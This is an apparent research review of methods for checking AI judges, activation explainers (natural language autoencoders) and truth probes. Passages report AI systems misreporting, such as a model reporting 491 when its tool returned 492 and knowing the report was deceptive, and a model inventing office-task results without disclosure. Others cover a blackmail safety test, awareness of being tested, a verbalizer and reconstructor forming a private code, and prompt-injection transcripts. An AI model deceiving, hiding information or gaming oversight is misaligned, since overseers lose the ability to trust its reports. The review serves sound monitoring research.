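A judge can pass the order test and still be biased. If it prefers long or confident answers, it will choose the same response in either order. Judges may also favour their own writing, a bias that Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) try to measure and reduce in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. Arena (2026), a company that collects people's votes on pairs of anonymous model responses, reports that judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. To find such biases, researchers need to compare the judge's choices with an outside source, usually human judgments.

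Raw agreement with people can be misleading, because two raters who guess will sometimes agree. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's *kappa*:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If two raters agree on 75% of items and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.5. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

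Norman and colleagues found that raw agreement on MT-Bench was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa, and they attribute the gap to chance agreement. Much of the gap probably comes from ties instead, because their raw figures leave out the pairs that people called a tie. If three verdicts were equally common, the best judge's kappa of 0.51 would correspond to raw agreement of about 67%, not the 85% they report.

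In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five current models judge 4,000 pairs of responses that an Arena user had voted on. They showed each pair in both orders and repeated the procedure twice more for 500 pairs.

| Judge | Same result in both orders | Same verdict in all three runs | Kappa with human votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.4% | 86.8% | 0.20 |
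| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.6% | 84.5% | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 85.8% | 100% | 0.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.0% | 94.2% | 0.27 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.5% | 80.7% | 0.05 |

Opus 5.5 was the most consistent across orders, but Flash-Lite and Haiku agreed more closely with people. The low kappas do not prove that the judges were wrong. Each label is one user's vote, and that user may have had unusual taste. Han and Kim also left out pairs that users had called a tie, so any tie a judge declared counted as a disagreement.

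Individual tastes matter less when many votes go into one comparison. Users had a clear overall preference in 23 comparisons between two systems. Haiku and Flash-Lite each matched that preference in 22, while Luna reached a clear conclusion in 14 and was right in 7. Requiring two judges to agree helped only when one was poor. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 comparisons and made the same mistake, so requiring them to agree removed no errors. Haiku and Luna agreed on only 8, and were right on 7 of them. Han and Kim point out that someone without human votes could not tell which case applied.

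A unanimous panel can still predict one person's preference poorly. According to Han and Kim, an analysis by Arena found that when twelve judges all chose the same response, the voter had chosen it only 60.6% of the time.

Judges do much better on questions with a definite answer. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and a model judge decided whether 90 responses broke a stated rule. Kappa was 0.71 between the judge and the people, and 0.76 between pairs of people. Norman and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.88 on JudgeBench, whose labels record objective correctness, and 0.49 on MT-Bench.

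### Consistent models and consistent answers

A developer choosing between judges has some reason to prefer the more consistent one. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how often 13 models changed their verdict when the order of the answers changed, and how often their verdicts formed a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. More consistent models tended to do better on two benchmarks with known answers, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.89.

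Even the best judges in that study, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, contradicted themselves in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. By the earlier formula, nearly an eighth of their verdicts in those cases must have been wrong, whatever the right verdicts were. People contradicted themselves in about a third of comparisons on complex tasks, which is another reason not to treat human labels as a perfect standard.

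In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) found the opposite relationship with a different kind of consistency. They asked a model to produce something with a certain property and then asked the same model whether the output had that property. In one test, the model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, and then answered the rewritten question. They ran such tests on ten models, covering 491 concepts.

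They compared the results with a collection of medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. For each model and medical concept, they measured how consistently the model applied the concept and how often it repeated the known mistakes, controlling for its accuracy on ordinary medical questions. More consistent models repeated more mistakes. The coefficient was 1.116, so the odds of repeating a mistake were about three times as high at perfect consistency as at chance-level consistency ($e^{1.116} \approx 3.05$).

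The association held between models, but when Mancoridis and Hitzig compared concepts within the same model, the coefficient fell to 0.147, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero ($p = 0.66$). A model's consistency on triage, for example, did not predict whether it was more likely to make mistakes about triage than about other concepts. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

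The association across models is also fragile because it is based on only ten models. It weakened substantially when the researchers removed one test, which measures whether a model produces and then endorses an answer with incomplete reasoning. A model that approves almost anything would score well on that test and might fail to flag missing safety advice. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated consistency from a tendency to approve answers.

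Both studies can be right. Weak judges are probably less accurate and easier to sway by changing the order, which would produce the correlation Feng and colleagues found. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared strong models after controlling for medical knowledge, and rewarded models for approving their own work. Both studies are more useful for choosing a model than for deciding which of its answers to trust.

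### Why the same error comes back

Some errors are common in the text that models learn from, like the misconception about aluminium in Tan and colleagues' study, so a model can repeat them however the question is worded. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. It attributes this to misconceptions, often combined with an option that looks right.

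Training after this first stage can make a model's answers more uniform. Developers usually adjust a model with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which makes outputs that people rate highly more probable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Wu and others, which found that code written by a language model varied less than the code in its training data. Code from models with RLHF varied even less, and changing the temperature or the prompt did not fix this. When answers vary less, resampling produces less of the disagreement that could expose a wrong answer.

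An error can also come from the prompt. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, with and without a short passage that looked relevant but did not change the correct answer. Each model answered every version five times at temperature 0.

The passage reduced accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. Their consistency hardly changed. Akimitsu's score is 1 if a model gives the same answer in all five runs, and falls by 0.2 each time the answer changes from one run to the next.

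| Version of the problem | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Without the passage, no explanation requested | 55% | 0.860 |
| With the passage, no explanation requested | 44% | 0.867 |
| Without the passage, explanation requested | 62% | 0.878 |
| With the passage, explanation requested | 49% | 0.869 |

Repeating the question would not have revealed the problem. Reading the explanations would not have helped either, since the final answer followed from the reasoning about as often with the passage as without it. The models rated problems as slightly easier when the passage was included, although that difference could be due to chance.

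Akimitsu reports that the passage led models with no reasoning mode to settle on one wrong answer, while models that reason by default changed their answers more often. The difference was statistically clear but small. The passage caused about one extra change of answer in every 13 sets of five runs for models that reason by default. It prevented about one change in every 12 sets for models with no reasoning mode, of which there were only five. Reasoning models lost about as much accuracy as the rest.

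To expose this kind of error, a user has to vary the passage that causes it. Rewording the question while keeping the passage would probably produce the same mistake. Deleting the passage might change the answer, but it is hard to know which passage to delete.

Examples in a prompt can have the same effect on a judge. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) studied a judge that read sample verdicts before accepting or rejecting answers. When most of the samples were acceptances, the judge accepted many more answers, which raised their measured accuracy by 26.8 percentage points on one benchmark and 15.6 on another. Samples that were mostly rejections did not bias the judge toward rejection. Repeating the judgment with the same samples would preserve the inflated score. Balancing the samples removed the inflation, but the judge remained unreliable on individual answers.

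### Errors that different models share

Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they can make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models tested on one set of multiple-choice questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models tested on another set, usually with ten options per question, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

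Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. But the more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even when they had different designs and came from different companies. A judge that shares an error with the model it is marking will mark the wrong answer as correct. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company.

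Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in the finance questions. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both answered 4,264 items, and would have shared about 45 errors if they had failed independently. Both were consistently wrong on 159 items, about 3.5 times the expected number, and they shared 282 errors of any kind, 6.3 times the expected number. Some excess is inevitable because certain questions are hard for every model, so these figures do not show how much of the overlap comes from a shared misconception.

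GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate as judges on one benchmark, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Difficult items could explain this, so *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tried to adjust for how hard each item was for smaller open models. The average correlation between leading models' errors hardly changed. That suggests shared blind spots, although the items that are hard for small models may not be the ones that are hard for large models.

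The same study tested whether preference training causes this overlap. It trained three open models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and the average correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. Preference training did not make the models share more errors in this experiment, but it may still make each model repeat its own answers.

Adding more models to a vote has limited value. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote did not always select it. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models marking health advice repeated 56% of another judge's wrong verdicts, about twice the baseline rate.

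Models with very different abilities share fewer errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the average correlation between a leading model's errors and a small open model's was only 0.07, compared with about 0.4 between two leading models. A panel of six leading judges was equivalent to 1.9 independent votes. Adding five small judges doubled that to 3.8 and raised the accuracy of the majority verdict from 90.0% to 91.5%. A panel of just GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was more accurate, at 93.3%, although it was equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes.

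## Explanations of internal activations at adjacent tokens

Researchers usually have only one model that can describe another model's activations, because this takes special training. They therefore compare the descriptions it writes at neighbouring tokens, rather than comparing answers from several companies' models as they could for an exam question.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

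An autoencoder compresses its input into a short code, then tries to rebuild the input from the code. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the code is a few short passages of English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build both halves of an NLA from copies of the model they are studying, the *target model*. The *verbalizer* receives one activation, inserted where a token would normally enter the model, and writes a description of it. The *reconstructor* receives only the description and tries to produce the original activation.

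In the first of two training stages, the researchers cut each text off at a random point and recorded the target model's activation at the last token. They then showed Claude Opus 4.5 the truncated text and asked which features a language model would use to predict what comes next. Claude never saw the activations, so its answers were guesses based on the text. The verbalizer learned to produce Claude's answer from the activation, and the reconstructor learned the reverse.

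The second stage uses reinforcement learning and needs no examples. The verbalizer describes an activation $h$, and the reconstructor turns the description into an estimate $\hat{h}$. The reward is higher when the estimate is closer:

$$r = -\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$$

The verbalizer learns to write descriptions that earn more reward, while the reconstructor learns to use them better. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's output close to what it wrote after the first stage. In early experiments that skipped the first stage, some verbalizers began to write garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

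Researchers measure success by the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and an FVE of 1 is perfect. The Claude NLAs typically reached 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 after the second.

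### Why false descriptions can earn a high reward

The reward does not measure whether a description matches the text or what the target model is doing. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, imagine a description that makes two claims: that the activation responds to apologetic words such as "sorry", and that its role is to help the model break bad news gently. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor. Replacing the second with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the reward only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstructed activation.

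*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia et al., 2026) gives a real example. A text stated that Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. An NLA for the small open model Qwen2.5-7B gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell, all in one description. The names are wrong, but they convey that the text is revealing someone's real name, and perhaps roughly how it is spelled.

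Such errors are common. Lek and colleagues checked the claims in descriptions from four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Depending on the NLA, the source text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims. The descriptions were still informative, since a judge that saw only the description could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time.

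Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims in their Claude NLAs stayed roughly flat during training. Deleting a true claim from a description usually hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one. This difference could have led training to remove false claims, but it was noisy.

In three open models that Lek and colleagues retrained, false claims became more common as reconstruction improved. The correlation between FVE and an index of unsupported claims and writing defects was 0.78, 0.90 and 0.96. Any two quantities that rise during the same training run will be correlated, so this does not show that better reconstruction causes false claims. The increase was moderate. Unsupported claims rose by up to 11 percentage points as a share of all claims and as a share of the text.

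Lek and colleagues reduced the problem by changing the reward. The standard reward depends only on the average of the activations that fit a description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A description that narrows this to east or west is informative, but the average is still zero, so the reward does not improve. In their Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation, and the reward measures how much the description helps remove the noise. For Gemma-3-12B, this lowered the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78% to 61%, while usefulness stayed about the same. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward doesn't require truth either.

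### Changing one claim at a time

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) measured how much the reconstruction depends on individual claims. The audit changed one specific claim at a time to a false alternative in descriptions from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, then ran the reconstructor again. Of 1,517 claims tested, only about 2% lowered the score by more than 0.05 when changed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The true share is probably higher, because a control test for a topic that the activation did contain detected it only 28% of the time.

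Paraphrasing the whole description preserved 89% of the score, while masking its content words preserved only 4%. The reconstructor therefore relies on the description's general meaning and very little on any single detail.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used the reconstructor to turn two competing descriptions into activations, then chose the description whose activation was closer to the real one. In 40 conversations, the NLA's own description was compared with eight descriptions of other conversations, and it was chosen in all 320 comparisons. A second test used alternatives that differed from the NLA's description in a single claim, such as "copyright" instead of "trademark". The NLA's description was chosen in only 60.2% of these comparisons, with a 95% interval from 47% to 73%, so the result could be due to chance.

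That result is probably weaker evidence about truth than it seems, because Denamganaï assumed that the original description was true. In Lek and colleagues' tests on other texts, 93% of the claims from the released NLA for the same model were unsupported or contradicted. If a claim was false before it was altered, both versions are false, and even a perfect judge of truth could only guess between them. Suppose one in five of the altered claims had originally been true. A perfect judge would choose the original in all of those comparisons and in about half of the rest, or 60% overall.

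A rival explanation with one changed claim increased the reconstruction error by 0.06 degrees on average, a light paraphrase by 1.78 degrees, and a description of another conversation by 23.86 degrees. The reconstruction score is therefore very little help in determining, for example, whether the user asked about trademarks or copyright.

### Starting from false descriptions

Claude's guesses in the first training stage could influence everything the verbalizer later writes. Lek and colleagues cite an experiment that tested this on Qwen2.5-7B. The experimenters changed Claude's guesses in several ways and then trained the NLA as usual.

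In one version, the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" was added to every guess. After the first stage, the verbalizer reliably ended its descriptions with this sentence. The sentence would have passed any test of recurrence because it appeared regardless of the activation, but reinforcement learning removed it completely in fewer than 100 steps. Descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, and a constant sentence cannot help the reconstructor tell activations apart, so the verbalizer earned more reward by using the space for words that varied with the activation.

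The experimenters then had Claude work a love of Carthage into the guesses themselves. This was harder to remove, but after 200 steps only 0.6% of descriptions mentioned Carthage.

False claims that vary with the text were much more durable. In the third version, the experimenters told Claude to make only false statements related to the text, and compared the result with an NLA that had started from normal guesses. "Plausible" in the table means that another Claude model judged a claim true of the text.

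| Claude's guesses | FVE after training | Plausible claims after first stage | Plausible claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false guesses reconstructed activations almost as well, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. This may be because Claude still quoted the last words of the text correctly, and those words help the reconstructor a lot. The reconstructor may also have learned a regular relationship between the false claims and the text.

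The normal NLA also became less accurate during training. It was a small model trained on 20,000 documents, and its claims were far less accurate than those of the Opus 4.6 NLA, so the percentages may not apply to larger models.

Training thus removes statements that are the same for every text, because they carry no information. This does not apply to a false statement that is specific to one text and stays the same throughout it. Comparing neighbouring tokens cannot reveal that kind of error either.

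### Recurrence at the last ten tokens

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested recurrence on texts similar to language model training data. They had the Opus 4.6 NLA describe the activation at each of the last ten tokens of a text. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the checkable claims from the final token's description and judged whether the text supported each one. The researchers then counted how often each claim also appeared in the earlier descriptions. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true.

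Part of this difference may come from the kind of claim, which the reported comparison does not hold fixed. In the same NLA, about 64% of claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28% of claims that named a person, place or other entity and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. Themes probably also recur more often, because a passage about Korean history is still on that subject nine tokens later, while the king in the explanation may be made up and differ each time.

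Suppose there are 500 claims about themes and 500 about details, and that the claims about themes recur 80% of the time and those about details 20%, whether or not they are true.

| | Recurring claims | True | Other claims | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themes | 400 | 256 (64%) | 100 | 64 (64%) |
| Details | 100 | 24 (24%) | 400 | 96 (24%) |
| All | 500 | 280 (56%) | 500 | 160 (32%) |

Recurring claims are true 56% of the time and other claims 32%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. But recurrence is no evidence that any particular theme or detail is true, so it would be a mistake to trust a quotation more because it recurs.

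The researchers recorded the specificity, truth and recurrence of each claim, so they could control for specificity by comparing details only with other details. No published study seems to have replicated the recurrence test, with or without this control. Later studies of NLAs have measured false claims in other ways.

The same problem arises when developers try to make NLAs more truthful. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. When they did this throughout training, false claims became rarer, apparently because the descriptions became vaguer. For an announcement by a Korean language programme that offered Cornell gift cards, the standard NLA produced false claims of connections with UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained with the new reward described an academic event "involving Korean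 language or cultural participation". This description is true and would probably recur at every nearby token, but it is much less informative. Adding the new reward only for the last 50 training steps worked better, making claims more accurate with only a small increase in vagueness.

### False claims that may recur

The same verbalizer writes all the descriptions, so its errors can recur. If it has learned to associate Korean historical records with the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", it may name that source at several tokens in a row, whether or not the text mentions it.

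Dingeto found a more extreme systematic error in small models trained on invented stories. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass, but the verbalizer described her at a market with a mirror. The reconstruction was excellent, and it got worse when Dingeto changed the false words. The verbalizer and reconstructor had developed a private code in which false words carried information only they could use. All five standard training runs produced such codes. A second reconstructor, which had never been given this verbalizer's descriptions, hardly depended on the false words.

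A verbalizer that used "mirror" as a code word would probably repeat it wherever the same information appeared. The released Qwen NLA does not seem to have this problem. Denamganaï found that when another model reworded its descriptions, the reconstruction typically changed by only 2.1% of the distance to another conversation's description, so the reconstructor was responding to ordinary English. About 5% of the rewordings damaged the reconstruction much more, for reasons that were not apparent from reading them.

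Sampling several descriptions of the same activation does not help much either. Dingeto had a judge that knew the truth choose the best of five, which reduced the share of false claims only from 74.7% to 68.8% because accurate descriptions were rare among the samples. Counting recurring claims could do better because it selects individual claims instead of whole descriptions, but the verbalizer must still generate the true claims.

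Even accurate descriptions can agree simply because the model's instructions keep the same subject relevant throughout a transcript. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina et al., 2026) generated 4.7 million descriptions, one for every token in four collections of transcripts. One collection, Tensor Trust, contains attacks on a model instructed to protect an access code. A judge classified 68% to 86% of the descriptions as about the threat, depending on the model. But such descriptions were more common outside the attacks than inside them, because the model's activations also represent protecting the code when it is simply following its instructions.

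In another collection, the attacker had hidden an instruction inside ordinary data. Descriptions of activations at tokens inside the instruction were 13 to 66 times as likely to be about the threat as descriptions at tokens outside it. Recurrence was informative here because the claim recurred inside the instruction, where the threat was, and was rare elsewhere.

### True claims that appear at few tokens

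Some claims should not recur at adjacent tokens, because they describe something that happens at only one point. In the rigged calculator case, where Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 although the tool had returned 492, the descriptions supported two claims. The first was that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and later looked back at that answer. The second, that it knew its report was deceptive or incorrect, came up only at the token where it gave the answer.

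Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the first claim with an attribution graph, which estimates how strongly internal features contributed to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem. When the model answered, it attended to both results, but more to its own. The graph supports the claim that the model used a stored answer, but it does not test whether the model regarded its report as deceptive.

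Requiring claims to recur would rule out the claim about deception even if it were true. Sampling more descriptions at the same token would show whether the claim appeared by chance in one sample, but a confabulation that recurs across samples would also pass this check.

Descriptions can also omit a belief that the model states openly nearby. In a safety test that gave Opus 4.6 an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the model sometimes wrote that it might be in a test, but the descriptions did not mention this suspicion even right next to those statements. So if a claim appears in one description but not in nearby ones, that is only weak evidence against it.

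Torrielli and colleagues studied NLA descriptions of twelve models that had learned to hint at a secret word (moon, ship or snow) without ever saying it. The descriptions named the word at only 14% to 27% of tokens. If a true claim has a 20% chance of appearing at each token, independently of the others, it will appear on average at fewer than two of the nine tokens before the last. It has a 13% chance of appearing at none of them and only about a 2% chance of appearing at a majority.

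These rare mentions were still informative. The researchers gave the models identical prompts that contained none of the three words. The verbalizer mentioned a model's own secret word at 12% to 25% of tokens, and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. One mention is therefore at least four times as probable if the word is the model's secret as it is if the word is one of the other two. Because the prompts were identical, the verbalizer must have got the word from the activations. Someone who required agreement across most tokens would have missed nearly all of this evidence.

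Single mentions can also be useful when false alarms are rare. To measure suspicion of being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if at least one description mentioned an evaluation. This rule counted 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. With independent errors, that corresponds to less than one mention per thousand descriptions. If each description had a 1% chance of mentioning an evaluation by mistake, the rule would count about 39% of ordinary transcripts.

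Bazzani and Mossing averaged the activations of neighbouring tokens and had the NLA describe the average, rather than comparing separate descriptions. They show that the best number of tokens to average depends on what one is looking for. Averaging 16 tokens reduces a signal present at only one of them to a sixteenth of its strength, but preserves a signal present at all 16. For secret words, which appeared mainly at the start of the model's reply, averaging more tokens made detection steadily worse.

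The result was different when the model invented information. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B office tasks that it could not complete, and kept the cases where it made up a result without disclosing it. Descriptions were about equally likely to mention the invention at any token of the invented passage, with phrases such as "mock license records", so averaging helped until the window became longer than the passage. The false alarm rate was about 1% in transcripts without inventions.

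An auditor usually doesn't know in advance how long a signal lasts, and describing every token takes a lot of computation. The Claude NLAs generate about 500 tokens for each activation, so covering transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. Torrielli and colleagues had some success choosing tokens by their place in the conversation, such as whether they belonged to the user's message or the model's reply. On three of their four collections, describing 5% of tokens was almost as likely to reveal the threat at least once as describing them all. But this method selects tokens whose descriptions are likely to mention the threat, so auditors need to know the false alarm rate for the same kinds of token.

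### Asking an activation direct questions

An *activation oracle* is a model that answers questions about an activation, such as which language the text is in or whether the target model suspects it is being tested. Researchers can reword the question while keeping the activation the same, which gives them another kind of nearby context.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made activation oracles by training their verbalizers further on questions with known answers. For example, a model might be instructed to discuss quantum mechanics in its next reply. They would record activations from later in the conversation and train the oracle to output the topic of that reply.

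The oracles' scores changed by as much as ten percentage points when the researchers replaced "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with a question like "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" The second question suggests an answer. An oracle that can't read the activation may give that answer, and may give it again when the question is reworded.

Oracles also produced confident but wrong answers. When the researchers asked why a model had given a particular answer about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle responded that users chose the phrase "C4YOURSELF" because it was memorable. The researchers found such errors harder to interpret than those of an ordinary NLA, because an oracle can base a made-up explanation on the question.

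They consider a claim stronger evidence if the verbalizer makes it without being asked about it. An oracle answering a yes-or-no question can easily repeat the same guess at several tokens, but a verbalizer that can write about anything is unlikely to mention Russian at several tokens by chance. The advantage is smaller for subjects the verbalizer often mentions anyway.

### Recurring claims about what a model is thinking

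Recurrence was most convincing in a case where the researchers could compare a claim with its alternatives. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five transcripts of this, in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model would switch to, well before it began writing in it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

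The verbalizer could not have learned the language from the reply, since an activation depends only on the text up to that token. It also did not mention foreign languages indiscriminately. The descriptions led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, and they later found some that paired an English translation of a prompt with an answer in the original language. Five transcripts are a small sample, but the recurring claim about the model's internal state led to evidence that did not depend on the NLA.

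Independent confirmation is often unavailable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading NLA descriptions for recurring themes and checking the resulting ideas by other methods. Šekrst and Geld object that this advice is least useful in the cases where people most need it. Researchers can check an explanation of ordinary behaviour by intervening in the model or searching its training data. If the explanation involves a hidden goal or a suspicion that the model never expresses, they may have no way to distinguish it from similar explanations, which leaves the recurring theme as their only evidence.

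Experiments that change how realistic a test looks offer partial evidence. Šekrst and Geld accept that they show the NLA detects some difference between tests and ordinary use, but argue that it could be detecting the prompts' artificial style instead of a belief about being tested. Either would persist across neighbouring tokens, so an explanation that recurs there doesn't show which one the NLA is detecting.

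Models with planted secrets would allow a better recurrence test than ordinary texts do. Torrielli and colleagues already have a description for every token and know each model's secret word, so they could measure how often a word is the secret when one, two or more nearby descriptions name it. This would extend the test to information that is absent from the text, although a secret word is much simpler than a belief or a plan.

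## Probes for truth across statements, layers and training runs

A truth probe outputs only one number, meant to be the probability that a statement is true, so it cannot invent details as a verbalizer can. In Tan and colleagues' tests, probes also caught many of the errors that resampling missed. But a wrong number is harder to notice than a wrong name, because readers cannot check it against the text. Researchers therefore test whether the number stays the same when they change something that should not affect it.

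### Training a probe on labelled statements

The usual method fits the probe to statements that people have labelled true or false, so that the probe outputs a number close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The probe reads the activation at a statement's last token, in a late layer. In "The earth is round", the activation at "earth" comes too early to represent whether the whole statement is true.

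Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained such probes on Meta's LLaMA 30b, using statements about subjects such as animals, cities and chemical elements. They left one subject at a time out of the training data and tested the probes on it. The probes were right 69% to 97% of the time, depending on the subject and layer, so they generalized to new subjects.

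The probes were right on 81% to 83% of scientific facts but on only 37% to 41% of negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to between 53% and 60%. The probes had apparently learned something that coincides with truth in affirmative sentences and often with falsehood in negated ones.

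The table lists tests other than negation, each using a change that should not affect a good probe's output, with an example of an error the test could miss.

| What changes | What stays the same | An error that could survive |
|---|---|---|
| The statement's wording | The model and the probe | The probe detects what most people believe |
| The token or layer | The model, the statements and the labels | Both places carry the same misleading feature |
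| The seed, or random starting values, for training the probe | The model and the training data | One misleading feature dominates the data |
| The model's weights, through further training | The probe and the statements | Further training leaves the misleading feature in place |

### Using consistency instead of labels

People can label only statements they know to be true or false. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a probe trained on such statements may learn to detect "true and easy to verify" instead of "true". In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which needs no labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

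For each yes-or-no question, they write a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" ($x^+$) and "Are cats mammals? No" ($x^-$). They record the model's activation for each text, then subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" and the average "No" activation from every "No". This is supposed to remove the trace of the word itself. A probe turns the two results into probabilities $p(x^+)$ and $p(x^-)$, and training minimises the average over all pairs of

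$$\bigl(p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\bigr)^2 + \min\bigl(p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\bigr)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. A probe could satisfy this by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to zero.

| $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
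| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The last two rows give opposite answers and have the same loss, so someone still has to decide which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever choice gave the higher accuracy, so their reported accuracy could not fall below 50%. The loss also falls when a probe's outputs move from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.99 and 0.01, even if the model's confidence is low. As Levinstein and Herrmann note, the probe's output therefore does not measure the model's confidence.

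CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers (corrected for any bias towards one label) and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. Its accuracy also varied about half as much from prompt to prompt as that of the models' answers. Burns and colleagues then put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on UnifiedQA was 82.1% before the change and 83.8% after, which suggested that CCS could find the right answer in the activations even when the model's output was wrong.

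### Other features that satisfy the condition

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the consistency condition does not single out truth. Take any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. Let $h$ be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and imagine a probe with $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$. Its loss is

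$$\bigl(h - (1 - (1 - h))\bigr)^2 + \min(h,\, 1 - h)^2 = 0$$

This is the lowest possible loss, and the probe's answers all come from counting letters. A second theorem applies to any trained probe, using a corrected loss that treats 0 and 1 symmetrically. Subtracting both probabilities for a question from 1 reverses the answer and leaves the loss unchanged. This works for any set of questions, so every possible set of answers can have the same loss as the trained probe's.

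The proofs show only that such probes exist. A simple probe may be unable to count letters, and training may never produce one that can. In practice, the result of CCS probably depends on which feature is most prominent in the activations, so Farquhar and colleagues tried adding prominent features unrelated to the answer.

The researchers tested CCS on film reviews, using Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. With ordinary prompts, CCS did well at telling positive reviews from negative ones. They then added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, or chance, and many of the probes identified the added word perfectly. Probes trained with labels worked well throughout, so the activations still contained the right answer.

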